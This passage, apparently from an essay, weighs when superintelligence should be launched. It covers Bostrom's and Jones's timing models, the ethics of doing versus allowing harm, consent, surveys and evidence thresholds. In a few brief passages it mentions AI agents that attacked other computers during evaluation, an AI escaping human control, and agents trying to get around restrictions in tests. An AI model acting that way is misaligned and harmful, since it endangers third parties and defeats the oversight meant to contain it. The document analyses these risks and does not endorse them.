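Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching today has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and that safety work reduces this risk by a tenth every year. If the background risk of catastrophe from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is slightly below 1 per cent. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, they should wait about 8 years and accept a risk from AI of nearly 9 per cent. Even someone who cares about all future generations may therefore want to hurry if the world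 is dangerous enough without superintelligence.

Binder's formula does not count ordinary deaths, such as those from heart disease, because other people are born and humanity continues. But on a person-affecting view, those deaths are the main reason not to wait.

### Growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones compared the risk of extinction with the benefits of economic growth in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year it runs. A planner can switch it off at any time, which ends the growth and the danger. Jones assumes that a year of life at today's living standards is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

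Suppose first that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare. The planner should then run the AI for the number of years *T* that maximises

*e*^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is the value of a year of life when the AI stops. The best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows about 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

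This result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. The calculation above uses a curvature of 1. At 2, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent, and at 3, after less than two and a half years, with a risk of about 2 per cent. The planner stops sooner because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption but still lose everything if they die. At a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so it would not justify more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

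The case for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine extending lives than on greater wealth, because longer lives compensate for lost years with more years. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life and left consumption unchanged, a planner who valued all years equally would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality as well.

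### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026) returns to the question from a person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper partly replies to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

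Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation she has only months to live. Whether and when she should have the surgery depends on how dangerous it is, how much it would extend her life, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

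His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

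(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be about 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, but even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. The calculation also gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44 per cent.

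In the copy of the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the copy he posted for discussion, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the same sentence has "plausible" instead. Both copies are labelled version 1.0. The weaker wording is more accurate, since the conclusion depends on an unmeasured risk and a treatment for ageing that nobody has developed.

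### The waiting time

His second model allows people to launch later, when safety work has reduced the risk. It uses five quantities:

- *t* is the number of years before the launch.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years gives 1/40, or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch: 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- *p*₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
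- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

After *t* years, the risk from launching is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). The remaining years that a person can expect are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she can then expect. At the best launch time, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers the total, so the derivative is zero. This simplifies to

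*p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) × (*m*₀ + *r*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁,

and solving for *t* gives the best waiting time:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.1 months for an initial risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent. In both cases, people launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. At that point, another year of safety work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would also lose about 2 per cent of the population. The option of waiting therefore lowers the highest risk at which people should launch immediately from 97 per cent to less than 19 per cent.

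The table shows how other assumptions change the wait, with safety still improving by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk of 20 per cent | Initial risk of 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| **All years count equally** | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| **3 per cent discount rate** | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| **3 per cent discount rate, and life after launch is twice as good** | No wait | 6.7 years |
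| **The same, but each extra year of life adds less value** | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because most of the extra years of life would come far in the future, while the risk of dying at launch is near. The last row reflects a common reluctance to gamble with one's life. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, even with a small bonus for winning.

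### Slow and fast progress

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. The table shows the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives without discounting, along with the risk at which launching becomes optimal under the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20 per cent | Wait from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 69 per cent | None | None |
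| **10 per cent** | 18.6 per cent | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| **50 per cent** | 3.4 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| **90 per cent** | 1.0 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| **99 per cent** | 0.5 per cent | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

When safety improves very quickly, the risk soon becomes low and there is little reason to wait any longer. When it improves very slowly, more people die during each year of waiting than that year's safety work could be expected to save. Similarly, a patient should postpone an operation if a much better surgeon arrives next month, but not if surgeons improve so slowly that she will probably die before a much better one is available.

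The result for slow progress is the most disturbing part of the model. If researchers have almost no idea how to make superintelligence safe, people should launch it at once, even with a 69 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. They should wait only if the risk is higher still. (For a risk of 95 per cent, the formula gives 31.4 years. The paper's table has 14.3, an error that a reader pointed out.)

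On an impersonal view, slow progress usually has the opposite effect. Under Binder's rule, people should wait about 170 years if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by 1 per cent a year. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, but humanity would have a much better chance of surviving.

### A short pause late in development

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until someone builds AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. After that, they can test AGI itself under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

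In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25 per cent a year for one year. These 16 months cut the risk almost in half. The next five years, at 5 per cent a year, cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. If AGI were available today and the initial risk were 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause would be 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods when the risk falls fastest. If the initial risk were 80 per cent, the best pause would be 6.3 years.

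Bostrom also asks what people should do if they can speed up the earlier stage. Suppose AGI would normally take five years to build, and the risk is 20 per cent. The best plan in the model is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Testing makes a fixed launch date less useful. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, so people test it repeatedly, launching early if it passes and waiting if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can stop waiting once the system has done well. This benefit depends on decision-makers being willing to change their plans when a test fails.

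The case for a late pause is plausible, but the size of the windfall is an assumption. The model also treats a finished system as harmless during the pause before launch, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked other computers while OpenAI was still evaluating them. If holding and testing a very capable system is dangerous, people have more reason to do some of the safety work before they build it.

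### Whether the cure arrives

The exact size of the 1,400-year figure matters little, although it seems the easiest part of the model to attack. Even if people could live forever after a successful launch, the risk at which they should launch would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. The result depends much more on whether superintelligence defeats ageing at all. If it raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, people should wait until the risk had fallen to 6.4 per cent. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, they would have to wait almost 11 years instead of 8 months. If it started at 50 per cent, they would have to wait more than 19 years.

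People might also get longer lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that other research would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would be about as bad for them as a delay of less than 10 years is now. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. The criticism is fair, because weaker AI might help to produce the breakthrough, and people could still use weaker AI during a pause before superintelligence.

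Remaining life expectancy also varies widely around the average of 40 years. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, an immediate launch is best for an 80-year-old with eight years left, while a wait of almost 13 years is best for a 20-year-old with 60 years left. No single launch date is best for both, so choosing one raises questions of fairness.

Another commenter points out that the model has only two outcomes after a launch: everyone dies, or everyone gets a long and healthy life. Superintelligence might instead obey a few powerful people who keep everyone else in servitude for centuries. Long life would then make the outcome worse, so this possibility favours a longer wait. Bostrom notes that an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone. The chance of death can therefore be lower than the chance of losing control, which favours a shorter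 wait.

### People left out of the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's omission of future generations. Bostrom's earlier work made their interests central to the study of existential risk, but he now leaves them for a later paper. The surgery analogy obscures this omission, because a patient's children live on if her operation fails, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would also prevent any future generations.

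Suppose that in 1500 an alchemist had offered humanity an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. Five per cent of 1,400 is 70 years, more than people could then expect to have left, so drinking it would have been the right choice under the first model. If people had drunk it, almost certainly nobody born since would have existed. A commenter on the paper similarly argues that this reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality.

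Bostrom replied in the comments that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and he wants to know what follows from each part before combining them. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and he denies in the paper that its models support any particular policy. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" there without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. Häggström worries that politicians and AI executives will adopt the paper's conclusion without the conditions it depends on.

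He also argues that the model leaves out what living people want. Many want their children to have families and their culture to survive, and a person-affecting view can include these preferences because existing people hold them. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want to wait for her grandson's sake while he wants to hurry for hers. Nothing similar offsets the wish that humanity should continue, and Bostrom sets that wish aside along with the impersonal view.

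The strength of this wish is uncertain. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, but he cites no survey. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills most of humanity with one that kills everyone. When asked directly, most did not consider extinction uniquely bad, but most did when told to suppose that the future would otherwise be extremely good. The second question is closer to the choice about superintelligence, since people who expect it to cure ageing also expect a very good future if it succeeds.

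Even moderate concern for future generations lengthens the wait considerably. One reader recalculated the model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. People making this sacrifice could still expect about 1,000 more years of life. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they should wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

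In the model, a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies is also as bad as a launch that certainly kills a fifth of humanity and saves the rest, because both reduce average life expectancy by the same amount. Someone who wants humanity to continue would consider the first far worse.

### An extra year or two

In Bostrom's basic model, with the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work is the best wait only if the initial risk is between about 21 and 23 per cent. Two years is far too short if the initial risk is 50 per cent, while at 5 per cent existing people would live longer on average if developers launched at once.

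Faster progress on safety makes Amodei's request easier to defend. If each year of work halves the risk, waiting one to two years is best when the initial risk is between about 7 and 14 per cent.

The exact length of a short wait matters less than these ranges suggest. The next table applies the basic formula to an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth every year.

| Wait | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Expected remaining years of life |
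|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20 per cent | 1,120 |
| **8.1 months** | 18.6 per cent | 1,121 |
| **2 years** | 16.2 per cent | 1,118 |
| **5 years** | 11.8 per cent | 1,094 |
| **10 years** | 7.0 per cent | 1,023 |

Waiting two years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy by about three years out of 1,121, or 0.3 per cent, but it also lowers the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points. For someone who counts only existing people, the two waits are almost equally good. Anyone who cares even slightly about whether humanity continues should prefer two years, and perhaps five. Despite these averages, people who die during the wait still lose out, and about 5 per cent of everyone now alive would die within two years.

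Bostrom and Amodei also disagree about when the extra time would be most useful. Bostrom wants developers to reach AGI quickly and pause before they deploy it widely, though he lists many ways a pause could fail or do harm. Amodei wants to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability. Both believe that researchers learn most from systems resembling the dangerous ones. If researchers can learn a great deal from current models, as Amodei thinks, developers can start gaining part of Bostrom's safety windfall now, before they build a system that might be too dangerous to test.

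## Harm caused and benefit withheld

Bostrom's basic model gives the same weight to a death in a failed launch as to a death from heart disease during the wait. The regulator in the heart medicine example also gave equal weight to deaths from a side effect and deaths from delay. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. If they are right, restraint is easier to justify than it would be if all deaths counted equally.

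### Andreessen's claim

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, rejected the distinction between causing harm and withholding a benefit in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they would have been prevented by AI that nobody was allowed to build. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that AI can save lives "if we let it", and that medicine is still in the stone age compared with what humans and machines could achieve together. In January 2026, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reposted a conversation about the manifesto on their firm's website.

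His claim needs four premises:

1. AI would save people whom nothing else would save in time.
2. Slowing AI development would delay the systems that save them.
3. AI would not kill as many people as it saved.
4. Stopping someone from being saved is as bad as killing them.

The first two premises depend on estimates of lives lost to delay, which vary enormously. A commentary in Fortune (2023) challenged the third by asking about the lives AI might end. It also asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That question has less force now that some people want to halt the general-purpose models that researchers might use to find cures.

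The word "murder" also implies an intention to kill, and people who support a pause don't want patients to die. Andreessen could drop the word and still say that these people kill, since a careless driver kills without meaning to. His argument would then depend mostly on the fourth premise.

### Killing and letting die

Suppose five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by driving over a man who has fallen on the road and broken his leg. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* uses this standard case to explain the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Driving over the man would be doing harm, while stopping and letting the five drown would be allowing it. Most people think you must stop, even though more people will die.

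The philosopher Warren Quinn defended this judgement by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies. If others could kill the man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say in what happened to him, and his body would in effect belong to the community. Quinn's reason also explains why consent matters, because a person can waive a right of this kind.

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an argument by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, although he only let the boy die.

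Quinn replied that two wrongs can be equally bad even if one is harder to justify. The police need less justification to enter a house without permission than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Jones had no justification, so his case doesn't show what would justify killing someone. This is a good reply, and it leaves the driver's case as strong evidence for a difference.

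It doesn't show how large the difference is. If each death from the side effect counts as much as three deaths from delay, the regulator should hold back the heart medicine when the chance of harm is above 10 per cent, rather than 25 per cent. If no number of lives saved could make up for one death from a side effect, doctors would have to give up nearly every medicine they use.

### Declining to build

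A developer who declines to build a technology, or builds it more slowly, at most allows people to die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a man whose accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village, and the man calls to stop the payment. He may be selfish, but he hasn't killed the villagers, because the money was his and they would have survived only with his help. Andreessen's charge is weakest when Anthropic delays training a model on its own computers, because its position is then similar to the man's.

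Letting people die can still be a serious wrong. A company that withheld a proven cure, although releasing it would cost almost nothing, would behave much like Jones. If it also used its patents to stop others from making the cure, it would be blocking their help as well as withholding its own.

### Forbidding others to build

A regulator who bans a technology blocks help from other people. In another of McMahan's cases, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has set up. An enemy of the man pulls the net away, and the man dies. Most people would say the enemy killed him, even though the enemy never touched him.

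Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. McMahan counts this one as doing harm, because the enemy had not provided the net and did not need to do anything to keep it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Hanser puts preventing a rescue in a separate category. He considers it as bad as letting someone die, or worse if what the victim needs doesn't belong to the person who prevents the rescue. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a separate category. They argue that people must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. On all these accounts, a ban is harder to justify than a company's own decision to wait, because a new drug or AI system belongs to the company and not to the regulator.

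The comparison with the net fits best when a dying patient wants an experimental drug, the company is willing to supply it, and nobody else is at risk. It fails when the rescue would endanger other people. Suppose a police officer stops the driver before he runs over the man on the road. The five drown, but the officer has not wronged them, because the driver had no right to save them in that way. If releasing an AI system would put bystanders in serious danger, a ban resembles stopping the driver more than removing the net. A small risk might not justify a ban, since people accept the risk of ambulances speeding through traffic.

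The comparison is also weaker when nobody knows whether the rescue would work. The firefighter's net was in place and would have caught the man. A company hoping to build an AI that might discover a cure has only a chance of saving people, and other researchers may save some of them anyway. This makes the loss from a ban smaller and less certain, though someone who destroys a net that had an even chance of holding still bears serious responsibility.

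### Whether the distinction applies to governments

Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued that the distinction has no moral significance for governments. If each execution would deter 18 murders, a government that chose not to use the death penalty would still be carrying out one set of policies against murder, knowing that another would lead to fewer deaths. They concluded that the government would be as responsible for the extra murders as for an execution. By the same reasoning, a regulator would be as responsible for deaths from delay as for deaths from a drug's side effects.

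*Doing, Allowing, and the State* answers that both packages involve government activity, but only one involves the government killing someone. A police officer on duty may no more drive over the injured man than a private citizen may. This is convincing about executions but much less so about drug regulation. A regulator that approves a drug with a hidden fault allows a company to supply something that kills people, while a regulator that bans a safe drug actively stops patients from getting help. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore gives a company a reason to hold back that the regulator does not share, and it may even count slightly against a ban. But a licence is an official assurance that patients rely on, so the regulator bears more responsibility than a bystander would. It seems reasonable for a regulator, though not for a company, to give about the same weight to deaths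 from faulty drugs as to deaths from withholding safe ones.

### Releasing the technology

A developer who releases a product that kills people has usually done harm. Responsibility is more divided when someone else misuses the product. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan a poisoning, the criminal does the killing and the developer has made it easier.

Quinn imagined a passenger on a train who sees someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train, but he lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that the passenger kills the person on the track, although he does nothing, because he lets the train run for his own purpose. A company that noticed its AI agents attacking a hospital's computers and let them continue because it wanted their results would be in a similar position.

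Developers also have duties after a release. Suppose a woman poisons a pot of tea in the morning and regrets it by the afternoon. She has time either to warn the man about to drink the tea or to save five strangers from drowning. The philosopher Nathan Hanna argued that she must warn the man, since otherwise she will have killed him. Similarly, a company that discovers a deadly fault in its product should fix or withdraw it before launching another product that might save more people. The company therefore has more reason to be careful before a release it can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

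A developer might argue in its defence that every action has consequences nobody can foresee. Even a trip to the shops changes the traffic, and so may eventually cause a fatal accident. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued that if doing harm is especially bad, people should avoid unforeseeable harm by doing as little as possible, which seems absurd. Charlotte Unruh answered that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the action increases someone's risk beforehand, which a trip to the shops doesn't noticeably do. A developer can't use this defence if its own tests have revealed a danger.

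### Consent to risk

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, but the patient in his comparison can refuse after her surgeon explains the danger. A developer who launched superintelligence would make that decision for everyone, including people who had refused and people who had never heard of the launch.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that nobody may expose other people to a risk of harm to their health or property. Without exceptions, this would forbid driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. He therefore allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Traffic endangers a pedestrian, for example, but it also brings her food to the shops and would take her to hospital in an emergency. By this standard, a company that wanted to launch superintelligence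 would have to show that a farmer in Malawi stood to gain from it and that her share was fair, even if the total benefits exceeded the total risks.

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them up, but they disagree about how to treat risk. Johann Frick gives the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Before the vaccination, the second vaccine seems better for every child. Afterwards, about 1,000 children will have died, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had. Frick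 defends judging the choice by each child's prospects beforehand, which favours the second vaccine.

Judged that way, a launch that greatly increased everyone's life expectancy would be hard to reject in favour of never launching. But a young woman could reject an early launch in favour of a later, safer one, and a man with a year to live could object to the delay. Frick's example doesn't settle their disagreement, because his second vaccine is better for every child.

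Governments also impose delay without consent. A man dying of pulmonary fibrosis never agreed to wait for safety research, and his family may vote for a party that opposes it. If a policy needed everyone's agreement, governments could neither permit nor forbid superintelligence. Hansson's exception has to cover restraint too, so a government that imposes a delay should be able to show that it treats the people who wait fairly.

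However, the two complaints are not always equally strong. Quinn's argument gives people authority over what others do to their bodies, but it doesn't entitle them to a treatment that endangers everyone else. The dying man's consent is a strong reason to let him have the drug if he wants to risk only his own life, but he can't consent on his neighbours' behalf to a launch that might kill them, even if his cure requires it.

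### What the public prefers

It is impossible to ask everyone in the world for consent, but surveys give some idea of what people would accept. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked more than 3,000 adults in the United States about the pace of AI. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if this meant fewer rules. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation.

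These results make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has agreed to rapid development. They are weaker evidence that people would accept a long delay, because neither question specified how many patients might die waiting for a cure. Both surveys also covered only Americans.

Answers about life and death depend heavily on wording. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one treatment would certainly save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same treatment was described as certain to let 400 die, only 22 per cent preferred it. A survey about pausing AI should therefore describe the choice both as lives saved by safety work and as lives lost to delay, and check whether the answers match.

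### The old, the sick and the poor

An early launch suits the old and the seriously ill better than the young, who can wait for better odds. Poor people also have less to lose if their lives are hard, and they would gain more if a successful launch made everyone rich. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch under prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

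He considers the objection that people in poor countries should prefer to wait because they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He finds a much smaller gap in the average number of years people have left, but people in poor countries still have fewer.

The argument also depends on whether the old or the young count as worse off. If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, the old have priority and the best launch date is earlier. If they are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young have priority and the best date is later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, when there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from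 having lived fewer years.

A more serious challenge is the view that a full life lasts about 70 years, so dying at 30 is a tragedy but living to 200 is not much better than living to 70. Anyone who believes this should want a much longer wait, since an early launch could deprive the young of a full life and offers the old little of value. Bostrom answers that people lose interest in extra years because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still value life after 70.

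Bostrom's argument from priority has other weaknesses. It assumes that poor people would receive the new treatments, but his paper sets aside how countries would share the benefits. If treatments for ageing reached rich countries decades before poor ones, the poor would face the same risk of extinction for a smaller gain. He also identifies the worse off by their prospects before the launch. If we look instead at how people's whole lives turn out, children killed by a failed launch would be among the worst off, and giving them priority would favour more safety work.

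### Killing many people to extend a few lives

One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that its basic test could endorse mass killing, because it treats a risk that everyone dies like the certain death of the same share of people. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 more years. The average would be

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

which is slightly more than the 40 years that people can expect without superintelligence. The launch therefore passes the test, although hardly anyone would consider it acceptable. The reader made the same objection to the model that allows for waiting. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent. In that model, this is no worse than killing 32 per cent of people for certain to lengthen the lives of the rest.

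Bostrom replied that the basic test shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. His later models include some of what the test omits, such as the declining value of each extra year. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. Such a lottery would also leave some people dead and others with extremely long lives, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone.

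The last difference is real, but many people would think it better for some to survive than for nobody to. His distinction between killing people and allowing progress helps a government that leaves companies free to build superintelligence more than it helps the company that launches it. The company would expose everyone to the risk by its own action, so it can't claim that it only allowed progress to continue.

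## How much evidence restraint requires

A regulator who knows how to weigh deaths from a faulty technology against deaths from delay must still decide how sure of the danger she needs to be before she acts. If she waits for proof, she may act too late, but if she acts on every suspicion, she will hold back nearly everything. Philosophers of science call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Many think the harm from such a mistake should affect how much evidence people demand.

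### Poison and belt buckles

The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic case for this view in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required should depend on "how serious a mistake would be". Suppose one factory checks that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient, and another checks a batch of belt buckles for defects. Both may use the same statistics, but the drug maker should demand much more confidence. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

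Critics objected that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to decide whether that is enough. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and so has still judged that the evidence is sufficient. This answer is not very convincing, because scientists can report a range and explain what it depends on, and because deciding what to believe differs from deciding what to do.

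The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better reason to doubt that scientists can leave such judgements to others, which is that they have to make some of them before anyone can calculate a probability. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so much that they settled doubtful cases by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their result.

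Counting every doubtful growth as cancer may lead to needless regulation, and counting none may leave the public exposed. Hiding from pathologists which rats received dioxin would normally reduce the problem, but in this study the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from those rats.

Each group contained only 50 females, too few to detect a dose that caused cancer in one additional rat in 100. The study found no clear effect at the lowest dose, but this doesn't show that the dose was safe. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

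People who test AI agents face a similar choice when they decide whether a doubtful action in a test record counts as an attempt to get around a restriction. They could publish two totals, one with the doubtful cases and one without. A regulator could then see how much the result depends on that choice and weigh the possible errors openly.

### From stakes to a threshold

Let *B* be the benefit lost in a false alarm, *H* the harm done by a missed hazard, and *p* the probability that the technology is harmful. If restraint would prevent the harm, it has the higher expected value when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold

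*p*\* = *B*/(*B* + *H*).

For the heart medicine, *B* was 2,000 lives and *H* was 6,000, so the threshold was 25 per cent. If *H* is 100 times *B*, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A regulator could then have good reason to hold back a technology that was 98 per cent likely to be safe. If restraint would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold would rise to about 2 per cent.

The stakes also determine how strong new evidence has to be. Under the formula for the tool that reads chest scans, the regulator should restrain a technology if the evidence favours harm by more than (*B*/*H*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1, where *p* is the probability of harm before the new evidence. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent. If *H* is 100 times *B*, the formula gives 0.09, so the regulator should restrain the technology unless the evidence favours safety by more than about 11 to 1. If *H* is only five times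 *B*, she should restrain it only if the evidence favours harm by more than 1.8 to 1. A test result that is twice as likely if the technology is safe as if it is harmful would therefore justify permission in the second case but not in the first.

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for reading radar screens, shows how the quality of a test affects this decision. Suppose a test gives each technology a danger score. Safe technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score *D*, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The larger *D* is, the better the test tells them apart. The regulator minimises her expected loss by restraining every technology that scores above

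*x*\* = *D*/2 + (1/*D*) × ln[(*B*/*H*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*].

The table shows what happens if she follows this rule and 10 per cent of technologies are harmful.

| | Weak test (*D* = 1) | Strong test (*D* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ***H* is 100 times *B*** | She restrains 97 per cent of safe technologies and misses 0.2 per cent of harmful ones | She restrains 24 per cent of safe technologies and misses 1.1 per cent of harmful ones |
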